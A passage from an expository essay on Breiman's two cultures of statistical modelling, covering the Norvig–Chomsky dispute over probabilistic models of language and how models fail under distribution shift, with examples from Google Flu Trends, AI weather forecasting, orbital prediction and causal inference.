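An observer can also rank the justices by seniority and count only each one's handshakes with more junior colleagues, which gives 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1). Or the observer can list the answers for 0 to 9 justices: 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36. Norvig regards all three as the same theory because they give the same number for every possible case, so no test on a court of up to nine could favour one over another.

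If Congress added a tenth justice, both formulas would give 45, but the table would have no entry (a decision tree fitted to the table would return 36, the value of its last group). We can trust the formulas for ten justices because they follow from the fact that everybody shakes everybody else's hand once, which would still be true. The first formula can also be adapted to a hockey game, where each player shakes hands only with the other team. With n players on each team, 2n people each shake n hands, and half of that total is n². So Norvig's own example supports part of Chomsky's complaint, since two models can be equally accurate on all the available data and one can still be more useful because somebody understands why it works.

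### Where Chomsky stands

Near the end of the essay, Norvig calls Breiman's paper the most relevant contribution to the discussion. He thinks Chomsky objects mainly to algorithmic modelling, because it describes what happens without explaining why.

Chomsky might seem to be a data modeller. Norvig compares his ideal to a linear regression in which the analyst knows that the process is a straight line and only has to estimate its slope and intercept. Chomsky's 1981 theory of pronouns has the same form. Spanish speakers say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", where English speakers say "I'm hungry". Chomsky explained the missing pronoun by a "pro-drop parameter" that is true for Spanish and false for English. A small set of such parameters would describe every language, and a linguist would only have to find each language's settings.

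But English speakers drop pronouns too, as in "Can't complain". By the rules of the data modelling culture, an analyst should repair or give up a formula that fits badly. According to Norvig, Chomsky "takes the opposite approach", keeping the simple, elegant model and giving up on the idea that it will represent the data well. Chomsky distinguishes competence, what speakers know, from performance, what they say, and makes competence the subject of linguistics, so slips, hesitations and casual omissions don't count against the theory.

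In Norvig's account, Chomsky takes a third position. He claims that his theory is true and does not accept usage data as a test of it. Data modellers, at least in principle, test their formulas against data, and algorithmic modellers test their predictions.

The third position is an interpretation of Norvig's essay, based mainly on the sentence about the opposite approach, and should not be attributed to him as his own classification. The titles of the essay and of the version he published in the magazine *Significance* in 2012 both refer to two cultures, and the 2022 textbook chapter also describes only Breiman's two.

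The description is also a little unfair to Chomsky. Norvig writes that Chomsky declares performance data off limits, but the passage Norvig quotes from *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) is milder. Chomsky says there that observed use of language "may provide evidence" but cannot be the subject matter of a serious linguistics. Similarly, spots of light on a photographic plate are evidence about stars without being the subject of astronomy.

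Norvig's stronger point is about who decides which observations to set aside. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, so "The earth quaked" is grammatical and "It quaked her bowels" should not be, but somebody wrote the second sentence. A theory that classes every sentence as either grammatical or ungrammatical must dismiss it as an error, without theoretical grounds, or allow "quake" an object and accept many unwanted sentences. A probabilistic model can give the use with an object a low probability. Like the spelling rule, a theory of competence can fairly exclude some cases if linguists can recognise them without relying on whether they fit the theory. Norvig thinks Chomsky has no such criterion and relies on his own intuitions about what is grammatical.

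Norvig also goes further than Breiman, who pictured a definite mechanism inside nature's black box, even if nobody could see it. Norvig doubts that a true function always exists. He sees languages as products of evolution and cultural change, with no ideal form behind them, and concludes that linguists can analyse them only with probabilistic models.

Norvig then says that people themselves must use something like probabilistic reasoning, because a listener receives a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant. He suggests that Chomsky missed this because Chomsky studied how people produce sentences, where the speaker already knows what to say. Norvig's claim is about what happens inside the black box, and an algorithmic modeller can't justify it by predictive success alone. It has to rest on the argument about listeners, which shows that they handle uncertainty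 somehow, but not that they store or compute probabilities.

### The quotation that Norvig disowned

Norvig is also the supposed source of a much more extreme view. In the June 2008 *Wired* article *The End of Theory*, the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, argued that very large datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. He quoted Norvig as saying, "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." The first half is Box's maxim, without his addition that some models are useful.

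In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called the sentence silly, denied having said it and said he disagreed with it. Before publication, *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about a similar remark he had supposedly made at a conference. He told them he had quoted Box accurately. His point had been that if a model will be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from data rather than have a person derive it laboriously. Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction."

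Norvig explains that even the simplest use of data depends on a theory. Someone who sees 513 heads in 1,000 coin tosses and predicts about a 50% chance of heads on the next toss assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin. A spelling corrector learned from data relies on the assumptions that each word depends on the few before it, that word frequencies stay the same over time, and that small typing errors are more common than large ones.

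The view he does hold appears in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. They note that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, and infer that theories of language may never be as elegant as those of physics. In his summary on Google's research blog, Pereira wrote that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were extremely elegant theories, and should "embrace complexity" with the help of data.

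The paper's main empirical claim is that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. The translation systems of the time mostly memorised phrases and their translations, and their builders added general rules only where these worked better than memorising, as with dates and numbers. In another case, researchers wanted a program to remove a car from a photograph and fill the gap with a patch from another photograph. Their algorithm gave poor results with thousands of photographs but worked quite well with millions.

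Halevy and colleagues criticized the "false dichotomy" between hand-written grammars and word counts, and did not propose doing without models. They pointed out that researchers can choose how to represent knowledge separately from how they acquire it, so a program can, for example, learn logical relations from data. Their case for data has held up much better than their case for simple models. They warned that abstract representations without counterparts in ordinary language were hard to learn, and recommended relying on words and word combinations. Today's language models are neural networks that learn such abstract representations, from far more text than anyone used in 2009.

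### Other ways of counting to three

Several statisticians have proposed a third culture, but none of them means Chomsky's position. Eloyan and Rose (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, keep data modelling, which they call parametric regression, and split algorithmic modelling into interpretable and complex algorithms. They follow Rudin in this. Analysts find and judge Rudin's small trees and scorecards as algorithmically as they do a random forest. Eloyan and Rose say they have no data on the size of each group.

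Eloyan and Rose also contribute to the dispute over "unanalyzed data", because data have usually been analyzed a good deal before they reach a model. Before researchers compare brain scans, software corrects for head movement and maps each brain onto a common template. Developers mostly build this software for healthy brains. In a study of people with multiple sclerosis, the mapping results varied significantly with the choice of program, and that choice would affect both a regression and a neural network fitted to the data.

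The computer scientist Jason Eisner drew a diagram called *The Three Cultures of Machine Learning*, which Liberman (2016) reproduced in *N Cultures*. Downes (2016) lists the three cultures as classical, Bayesian and deep learning. Eisner cites both Breiman and a 1998 paper in which Bradley Efron described three competing philosophies of statistics. Eisner's scheme mixes a dispute about probability with a choice of model, so its categories can overlap, as when a neural network is Bayesian.

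*Statistical modeling: the three cultures* (2020) proposes a hybrid culture that combines prediction with inference, for example by using machine learning to estimate causal effects. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) argues that Breiman overlooked mechanistic models, which scientists derive from theory, such as the differential equations of an epidemic. This third group is the closest to Chomsky's position, because the theory comes before the data. But epidemiologists fit their equations to case counts and expect to have to explain a poor fit.

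### What Chomsky's side can reply

Chomsky had put his case at more length in a lecture in October 2010, parts of which Liberman transcribed for Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Physicists, Chomsky said, don't look for the laws of motion by filming falling leaves and running a massive statistical analysis on the tapes. They design experiments that remove complications, and Galileo's classic experiments were partly thought experiments. Chomsky also said that nobody would study how bees communicate by collecting a huge library of videos of swarming bees.

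Chomsky repeated the argument in an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. He said that a powerful computer fed endless videotapes of the view from a window might predict what would happen outside better than any physics department could, but nobody would have learned any physics. Norvig's essay has no good answer to this example. How leaves move outside the window depends on wind, leaf shapes and the habits of local gardeners, and a very good predictor could capture all of that without anybody learning that light and heavy bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum.

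Liberman grants that one reading of Chomsky's argument is entirely correct, since explanation is the main aim of science and often requires abstraction. But he shows that Chomsky's bee example is a bad one. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for work that included decoding the honeybee's dance, distrusted contrived experiments. He took up the subject because a distinguished scientist had concluded in the laboratory that bees were colour-blind. His student Martin Lindauer recorded everything one bee did in its 25-day life. In 2005 researchers used radar to track 17 foraging bees and measure how well they followed the directions in a dance. Bee scientists had too few observations, and Liberman suspects they would be delighted with a million flight paths.

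Each example can hold for its own subject. Researchers can isolate a falling body from the wind, because the wind is a separate cause. It is less clear that they can isolate a speaker's grammar from memory, context and plausibility, which all have an effect whenever someone speaks or judges a sentence.

Other defenders accept that statistical methods work as engineering but dispute how much they explain. Martin Kay, a pioneer of computational linguistics, said in a 2005 speech quoted by Language Log that statistics are useful for resolving ambiguity. Grammatical analysis often leaves several possible readings of a sentence, and choosing between them takes knowledge of the world. Counts of neighbouring words stand in for that knowledge, and Kay called the result an "ignorance model". He thought it was a useful stopgap but "pathetically inadequate" as a substitute for knowledge of the world.

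The essay's rhetoric also drew complaints. Norvig likens Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, a television presenter who had cited the tides as something nobody could explain. He calls Chomsky "perhaps a bit of a Mystic" for quoting Plato's idea that people remember knowledge from an earlier life. A commenter at Language Log who mostly agreed with Norvig thought the second remark unfair, because Chomsky mentions Plato only as a precursor and locates innate knowledge in the brain. The passage Norvig quotes supports the commenter, since Chomsky restates Plato's answer there in terms of "human biological endowment".

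### Language models as evidence about grammar

In 2011 Norvig could only argue that better probabilistic models would learn more of grammar. Linguists can now test models that write fluent prose. They usually compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". This removes most of the effect of unusual subject matter, since both sentences share it.

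Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald defend this work in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They reject both the claim that linguists can learn nothing about human language from language models and the claim that the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. They see the models as proofs of concept for theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and speakers learn it from use. Their view is close to Norvig's, but they claim less about what goes on in the brain.

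Chomsky instead tests whether a model distinguishes possible human languages from impossible ones. In a *New York Times* essay of March 2023, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn both kinds equally easily. An impossible language is one that children could not acquire in the normal way, such as one whose rules depend on counting words. The objection is serious because a theory of human language should explain why languages take some forms and never others, and a learner that absorbs anything equally well cannot help with that.

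Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered English text to create impossible languages and trained GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, on each from scratch. Some languages had their words shuffled at random. In others, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb. GPT-2 had more trouble learning the impossible languages than English, which contradicts the claim, at least for this model.

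The counting rules matter most, since nobody expected randomly shuffled words to be easy to learn. Tim Hunter objected that the experiment doesn't test these rules properly, because its control language put the marker directly after the verb. A marker four words away may be harder to learn simply because it is further from the verb. Linguists claim that human grammars use phrase rules where they could have used counting rules, so the fair comparison is between a counting rule and a phrase rule of similar difficulty.

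Chomsky has long maintained that children end up knowing more grammar than the speech around them could teach. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir use language models to argue for the same conclusion. They examined questions such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both verbs. Such sentences are rare, but adult speakers have firm judgements about them. Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not learn the pattern adequately. One of them improved considerably when the researchers added more examples to its training data, which suggests that the original data contained too little evidence of the pattern. If so, children must bring something to the task that these networks lack.

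Whatever children have that these networks lack need not be a grammar. A better general-purpose learner might succeed where these few networks failed, and children also see and do things while they listen. But testing the networks this way follows the method Norvig recommended in 2011, which is to study where a model succeeds and fails and how well it learns from a given amount of data.

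## What happens when conditions change

The table and the formulas in Norvig's handshake example agree on every court of up to nine justices and disagree on a court of ten. Many models have the same problem because they are used under conditions that their data did not cover. Statisticians call this change in conditions a distribution shift. The usual checks in both cultures miss it because goodness-of-fit tests and test sets rely on data from the old conditions.

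### Two kinds of shift

The probability of meeting a case with inputs x and outcome y is a product:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a hospital might start admitting older patients while the risk of death at each age stays the same. In *concept shift*, p(y | x) itself changes, as when a new drug halves the risk at every age.

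Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University write the average error of a model f with the same two factors, where ℓ is the cost of a wrong prediction:

$$\int p(x)\left(\int \ell(y, f(x))\,p(y \mid x)\,dy\right)dx$$

A change in either factor can therefore change the error of a fixed model. Covariate shift has little effect on a model that estimates p(y | x) correctly everywhere. But most models only approximate p(y | x), and fitting makes them accurate where the old cases were common, so their error can grow when new cases fall elsewhere.

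Some changes affect both factors. Suppose that flu makes the same share of patients cough every year. In an epidemic more people have flu, so coughs are more common and each cough is more likely to mean flu. A diagnostic model fitted in a quiet year will then underestimate the risk of flu.

According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, cross-validation within one dataset cannot detect the effects of changed conditions, because all parts of the dataset come from the same conditions. The analyst has to compare different datasets.

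### A falling body

With no air in the way, a body dropped near the Earth's surface falls

$$d = 4.9\,t^2$$

metres in t seconds. Suppose that a researcher who doesn't know this formula has a thousand exact readings, evenly spaced between 0 and 2 seconds. Least squares gives the line d = 9.8t − 3.27, with an R² of about 0.94. Its typical error is 1.5 metres. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the outcome of the most similar recorded case, is never wrong by more than about 2 centimetres on times within this range.

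| | Distance at 1.5 seconds | Distance at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 11.0 m | 78.4 m |
| Straight line | 11.4 m | 35.9 m |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.0 m | 19.6 m |

At 4 seconds, the nearest recorded case is the one at 2 seconds, so the model predicts 19.6 metres. A decision tree or a random forest would predict about the same, since each averages recorded outcomes and none of those exceeds 19.6 metres. The line's prediction is closer, but its 95% prediction interval runs only from about 33 to 39 metres, because the textbook formula again treats the line's errors as random noise.

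The law of falling is the same at 4 seconds as at 2, so this is pure covariate shift. When the new inputs lie inside the old range, the analyst can often correct the model by reweighting the old cases. Each case gets the weight q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the old density of the inputs and q(x) the new one. (The Carnegie Mellon notes print this ratio upside down.) Suppose all future drops will last between 1 and 2 seconds. Readings before 1 second get a weight of zero, and the refitted line, 14.7t − 10.6, has a typical error of 0.37 metres on those drops, compared with 1.5 metres for the original line. Reweighting can't help at 4 seconds, because there are no old cases there. Even inside the old range, according to the notes, a handful of cases can end up with most of the weight.

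On the Moon, the same body falls only 0.81t² metres in t seconds. The times can be the same as before, but the matching distances are different, so this is concept shift. That classification depends on which inputs the researcher records. If the readings had included the strength of gravity, the Moon's gravity would be an unusual value of that input, and the change would be covariate shift.

### A known mechanism and a convenient formula

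The correct formula succeeds at 4 seconds. Physicists trust it beyond the readings because it follows from laws they have tested on other bodies, at other heights and on other planets. Its simplicity does not explain its success, since the straight line is just as simple.

A plot of the line's residuals would show a bend here, and a careful data modeller would reject the line. But a narrow enough range would hide the bend, as with y = x². A line fitted only to readings between 1.9 and 2.0 seconds could pass every check, and its prediction at 4 seconds would be 20 metres short.

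The data modeller might also add a t² term for convenience, as Breiman added squares to his ozone regression, and arrive at 4.9t². This would be the right formula, but the readings alone could not justify using it at 4 seconds, because other curves nearly match it between 0 and 2 seconds and then diverge.

The correct formula also fails once air resistance matters. For a skydiver whose speed levels off at 55 metres per second, with air resistance that grows with the square of the speed, the formula is only 0.4 metres too high after 2 seconds. After 20 seconds it gives 1,960 metres, but the skydiver has fallen about 890. A physicist can predict this failure because the derivation assumes that gravity is the only force, and can repair the formula by adding a term for the air. On the Moon, the form d = ½gt² still holds, and one timed drop is enough to find the new value of g. The fitted line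 has no such derivation to show when it will fail or how to correct it.

Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee a good forecast, either, as the underspecified epidemic model showed.

### Cox's objection

David Cox focused his 2001 reply to Breiman on changed conditions. He accepted, though "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be the better choice when the cases to predict closely resemble the data. His examples were short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. Even there, he wanted to know how stable the predictor would be in use and how often it would need recalibrating.

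Cox wrote that much prediction is "under quite different conditions from the data". One of his examples was predicting the course of Britain's epidemic of variant CJD, the fatal brain disease that people caught from cattle with BSE. In 2001 nobody knew how many Britons were already infected, and there had been no earlier epidemic to learn from. Another example was predicting how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect American cancer rates. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the process and links to other evidence.

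The objection is sound, but it supports data modelling only when the model expresses real knowledge of a process, and Breiman accepted such models too. It doesn't justify a formula that an analyst chose because the software offered it. Cox's X-ray question also differs from the CJD question because it is about the effect of deliberately changing an input.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (*Nature*, 2009). The CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late, and Google wanted an estimate within a day.

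The final formula could hardly have been simpler:

$$\text{logit}(I) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use flu-related terms, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Ginsberg and colleagues had a computer choose the terms. It tested 50 million common searches one at a time against the CDC's past figures, fitting 450 million models, and kept a combination of 45 searches. On held-out weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

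The first failure came within months, when the original formula completely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring, outside the usual flu season (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). In September 2009 Google introduced a new formula for the United States, fitted with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

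The new formula overestimated flu instead. In February 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014). BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* quotes their finding that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The article adds that Google's estimates repeatedly failed to beat forecasts made from the CDC's two-week-old figures.

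Lazer and colleagues gave two main explanations. The first was that Google matched 50 million candidate search terms against only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by accident. Its developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu's. Terms that track winter rather than flu will pass a test on ordinary winters but fail in a spring pandemic. The second explanation was concept shift. Google kept changing its search service, for example by suggesting further searches to people who looked up their symptoms, and these changes could increase flu searches even when flu itself had not increased.

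Lazer and colleagues wanted to keep using the search data. Combining it with the CDC's delayed figures and continually refitting the formula gave substantially better estimates than either source alone. They thought that with this routine, Google Flu Trends "could have largely healed itself".

This failure can't be attributed to one culture alone, because the formula had two coefficients that anyone could read, and an algorithm selected the terms.

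### Weather records

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because physical and learned models forecast the same days. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, solves equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of weather since 1979, to predict a later state of the atmosphere from the present one.

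In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three such networks and HRES on values outside the range of the networks' local training data. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this count, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the networks had smaller average errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES did better on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast lengths.

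The networks' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast temperatures that were too low on the hottest days and too high on the coldest, as if each place had a soft limit on how extreme a forecast could be. The nearest-neighbour model of the falling body has a similar but hard limit, and its predictions never exceed 19.6 metres.

A record temperature is a rather mild test of novelty, because a temperature unheard of in one town may be ordinary in another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained the network FourCastNet on three versions of the ERA5 data: the full set, a set without any sample that contained a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5), and a control set that kept the strong storms but dropped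 the same number of samples at random. They then tested each trained network on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The three versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so the usual scores did not reveal that the version trained without strong storms would fail on the strongest ones. The full and control versions forecast those storms fairly well. A cyclone is stronger the lower the pressure at its centre, and Category 5 storms in these data fall below 970 hectopascals. The forecasts from the version trained without strong storms barely went below 980, and when they started from a storm that was already strong, they wrongly showed it weakening. A forecaster who relied on this version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

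But when Sun and colleagues removed only one ocean's strong storms from the training data, the network still used much of what it had learned from those in other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics had not helped, although their central pressures were just as low, because different physical processes drive them. The network could therefore apply what it had learned to a new place if it had trained on storms of the same kind.

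Newer networks have changed the comparison with physics. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that Zhang's group compared forecasts of different kinds. Engineers train networks like GraphCast to minimise squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES, a physical model, forecasts a single possible course of the weather. Suppose the old record is 41 degrees and tomorrow will bring either 37 or 43, with equal chances. The network's best forecast is 40, so it never forecasts a new record, while a single run of a physical model forecasts 43 half the time.

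This explains why the networks forecast too few records, but it cannot fully explain their larger errors. On days that reach 43 degrees, the average forecast is always 3 degrees off, while the single run is either exactly right or 6 degrees off, which gives a larger mean squared error. HRES must have had some other advantage on the record days, such as better information about them or a tendency to forecast higher temperatures.

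Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together give probabilities. They tested two recent networks, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat records of 2022. Three days ahead, the networks' probabilities for a record had squared errors 21% and 24% smaller than those of the European Centre's physical ensemble. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, and 9% to 17% were hotter than every member of WeatherNext 2's ensemble.

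Even the list of records is uncertain. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's starting estimates as the truth, and these contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and the two lists share only 317,268. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, the networks lost much of their lead, and at some hours the physical ensemble was better. The networks were ahead again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out limits on what the networks can extrapolate.

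Results for cyclones are also mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storms' positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which the physical ensemble forecast more accurately. Part of this error may come from the training data, because ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds.

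The evidence from 2026 therefore does not support a general rule that learned models fail on extremes. The experiment by Sun and colleagues is still the clearest sign of a limit, because it removed every comparable storm from the training data, but it tested only one network, an older one.

### Orbits

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity give nearly the same positions for the planets, but only Newton's gravity also applies to falling bodies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which one a neural network would learn. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

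Vafa and colleagues then trained the same network a little further, to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. They also used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's forces in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different, nonsensical law for each sample, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When they used the forces from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

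Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to design choices. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network started with no information that neighbouring bins were close in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs, and varied how many past positions the network received. They then tested whether a weighted sum of the network's internal values could reproduce physical quantities.

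With 100 past positions, the internal values predicted the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, they predicted the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because together they fix where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

The network with the longer history predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An analyst who chose between the two by held-out accuracy, as Breiman recommended, would have picked this Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with conditions unlike its training data.

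### Are simple models sturdier?

Data modellers sometimes claim that simple models hold up better when conditions change. David Hand made the best-known case for this in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He argued that simple methods usually capture most of what can be predicted, and that the small extra gain from a complex method often depends on fine details of the old data, which are likely to change when the population drifts.

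The falling body shows why this cannot be a general law. The line was closer than the nearest neighbour at 4 seconds because the body kept falling. If the researcher had dropped it from a tower 19.6 metres high, it would have landed after 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the nearest-neighbour model would then be exactly right, the line would be 16 metres out, and the true law of falling would have the largest error.

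Tests on real tables of data don't support a general advantage for simple models either. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt, 2023) collected 15 yes–no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education, each with a real change of conditions. Across the models, accuracy before and after the shift followed a straight-line trend, so models that did better in the old conditions generally did better in the new ones too. Training methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between old and new accuracy, but they also lowered accuracy on the old data.

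A larger comparison, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers five datasets and 86,000 model configurations, from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. Concept shift was the most common kind of change. In one task, a model fitted to census data from California predicts whether people in Puerto Rico earn more than 50,000 dollars. Wages are much lower in Puerto Rico, so people of the same age, schooling and type of job have different odds of earning that much. A logistic regression or a forest that has learned the Californian odds will be wrong there. Liu and colleagues also warn that findings from covariate shift, such as the ranking of methods, may not hold when the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

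Hand's argument still applies in a narrower form. When a complex model performs only slightly better than a simple one, a modest change in conditions can eliminate its advantage, and the simple model is easier to inspect and refit.

### Looking for what stays the same

Some researchers try to find relations that hold under many conditions and to predict from those alone. Consider a made-up town in which contact with infected people (x₁) causes flu (y), and flu causes web searches (x₂):

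$$y = x_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = y + \eta$$

The noise ε has variance 1, and η has variance 0.25. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, with an average squared error of 0.2. The best prediction from contacts alone is x₁, with an error of 1. On any test set from the town, predictions that also use the searches will have a lower error.

Now suppose news coverage makes people search for many different reasons, and the variance of η rises to 4. The error of the two-input model rises from 0.2 to 2.6 because searches no longer follow flu as closely. Flu still arises from contacts as before, so the error of the contacts model stays at 1.

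Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a procedure in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (2016). The analyst takes data from several environments, such as different towns or years, and tests every possible set of inputs to see whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. The inputs in every passing set are, with high probability, direct causes of the outcome. In the example, {x₁} passes, and any set containing x₂ fails if the data include both quiet and newsworthy years.

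The procedure assumes that the environments differ, but that the outcome arises from its causes in the same way in all of them. A new strain of flu that spread more easily would break this assumption, because it would change the relation between contacts and flu. The environments must also differ in the features that could mislead the model. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project that classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased. The healthy samples were all lit from the left and the diseased ones from the right, and the classifier learned the direction of the light. More images from the same laboratory would not have revealed this, but images from a second laboratory with different lighting could have.

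Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by training a network to find features whose relation to the outcome is stable across environments. But *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared such methods on seven image collections and found that ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as any of them when tuned with equal care.

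A causal model may also be quicker to update after a shift. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) treats shifts as interventions that change one mechanism and leave the others unchanged. An analyst who knows which variable causes which would then have to update only the part that changed. The paper confirms that the causal model adapts much faster when the intervention acts on the cause. When it acts on the effect, a model that reverses the causal direction is in some cases consistently faster.

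### Pearl's critique

In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"* (2021), Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, welcomed the separation between fitting data and interpreting them. He has argued for decades that fitting data cannot by itself show what would happen if somebody changed an input. That requires assumptions about causes, which p(x, y) does not contain.

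Cox's X-ray question shows the difficulty. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have persistent symptoms, and the clinic scans 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. The risk of a cancer diagnosis is 10% with symptoms and 1% without, and the scan has no effect on it. The risk is then 8.2% among scanned patients and 2.8% among the rest. If the records omit symptoms, a logistic regression and a random forest will both correctly predict a higher risk for scanned patients, but scanning fewer people would not prevent any cases.

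Pearl writes p(y | do(x)) for the outcome when somebody sets x, to distinguish it from p(y | x), the outcome among cases where x occurred by itself. If the records include the symptoms, s, and nothing else affects both scanning and cancer, then

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s p(y \mid x, s)\,p(s)$$

This gives 5.5% with or without a scan. The calculation is right only because symptoms come before the scan and influence who gets one. If s were caused by the scan, such as a finding on the image, the same sum could give a wrong answer. The data look the same in either case, so the analyst has to know the order of events from another source.

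An intervention can also cause concept shift. If the clinic began choosing patients for scans by lottery, the cancer risk among scanned patients would drop from 8.2% to 5.5%, although cancer would arise exactly as before. The old model would fail because a scan would no longer be a sign of symptoms.

In both of Breiman's cultures, a model can fit the data without showing whether the inputs x cause the response y. A data model such as y = f(x, ε, θ) looks like a statement about how nature produces y, but least squares fits it the same way whether x causes y, y causes x or something else causes both. Breiman lists information as a goal of data analysis without distinguishing between these cases.

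### Combining physics with learning

A physicist who knew about gravity but not air resistance could keep the known part and learn the rest. The acceleration of a falling body is g minus some unknown function of its speed, and a flexible model can estimate that function from recorded falls. The combined model would carry over to new starting heights, because it would still correctly describe how speed and distance build up, but it would be unreliable at speeds that nobody had recorded.

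Weather services already combine the two in a simple way. They run a physical model and then correct its output statistically, because the raw forecasts have known local errors. Wessel and colleagues fitted such a correction for every place and forecast length, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It takes the average m and the variance s² of the physical ensemble and issues a bell curve with

$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{a seasonal term}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2$$

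The correction cut the share of heat records that exceeded every forecast from about 40% to between 9% and 16%, matching the networks. But it overestimated the chance of records, and only 72 occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the bell curve puts too much probability on extreme temperatures. The learned part of a hybrid can therefore be wrong about extremes even when the physical part is not.

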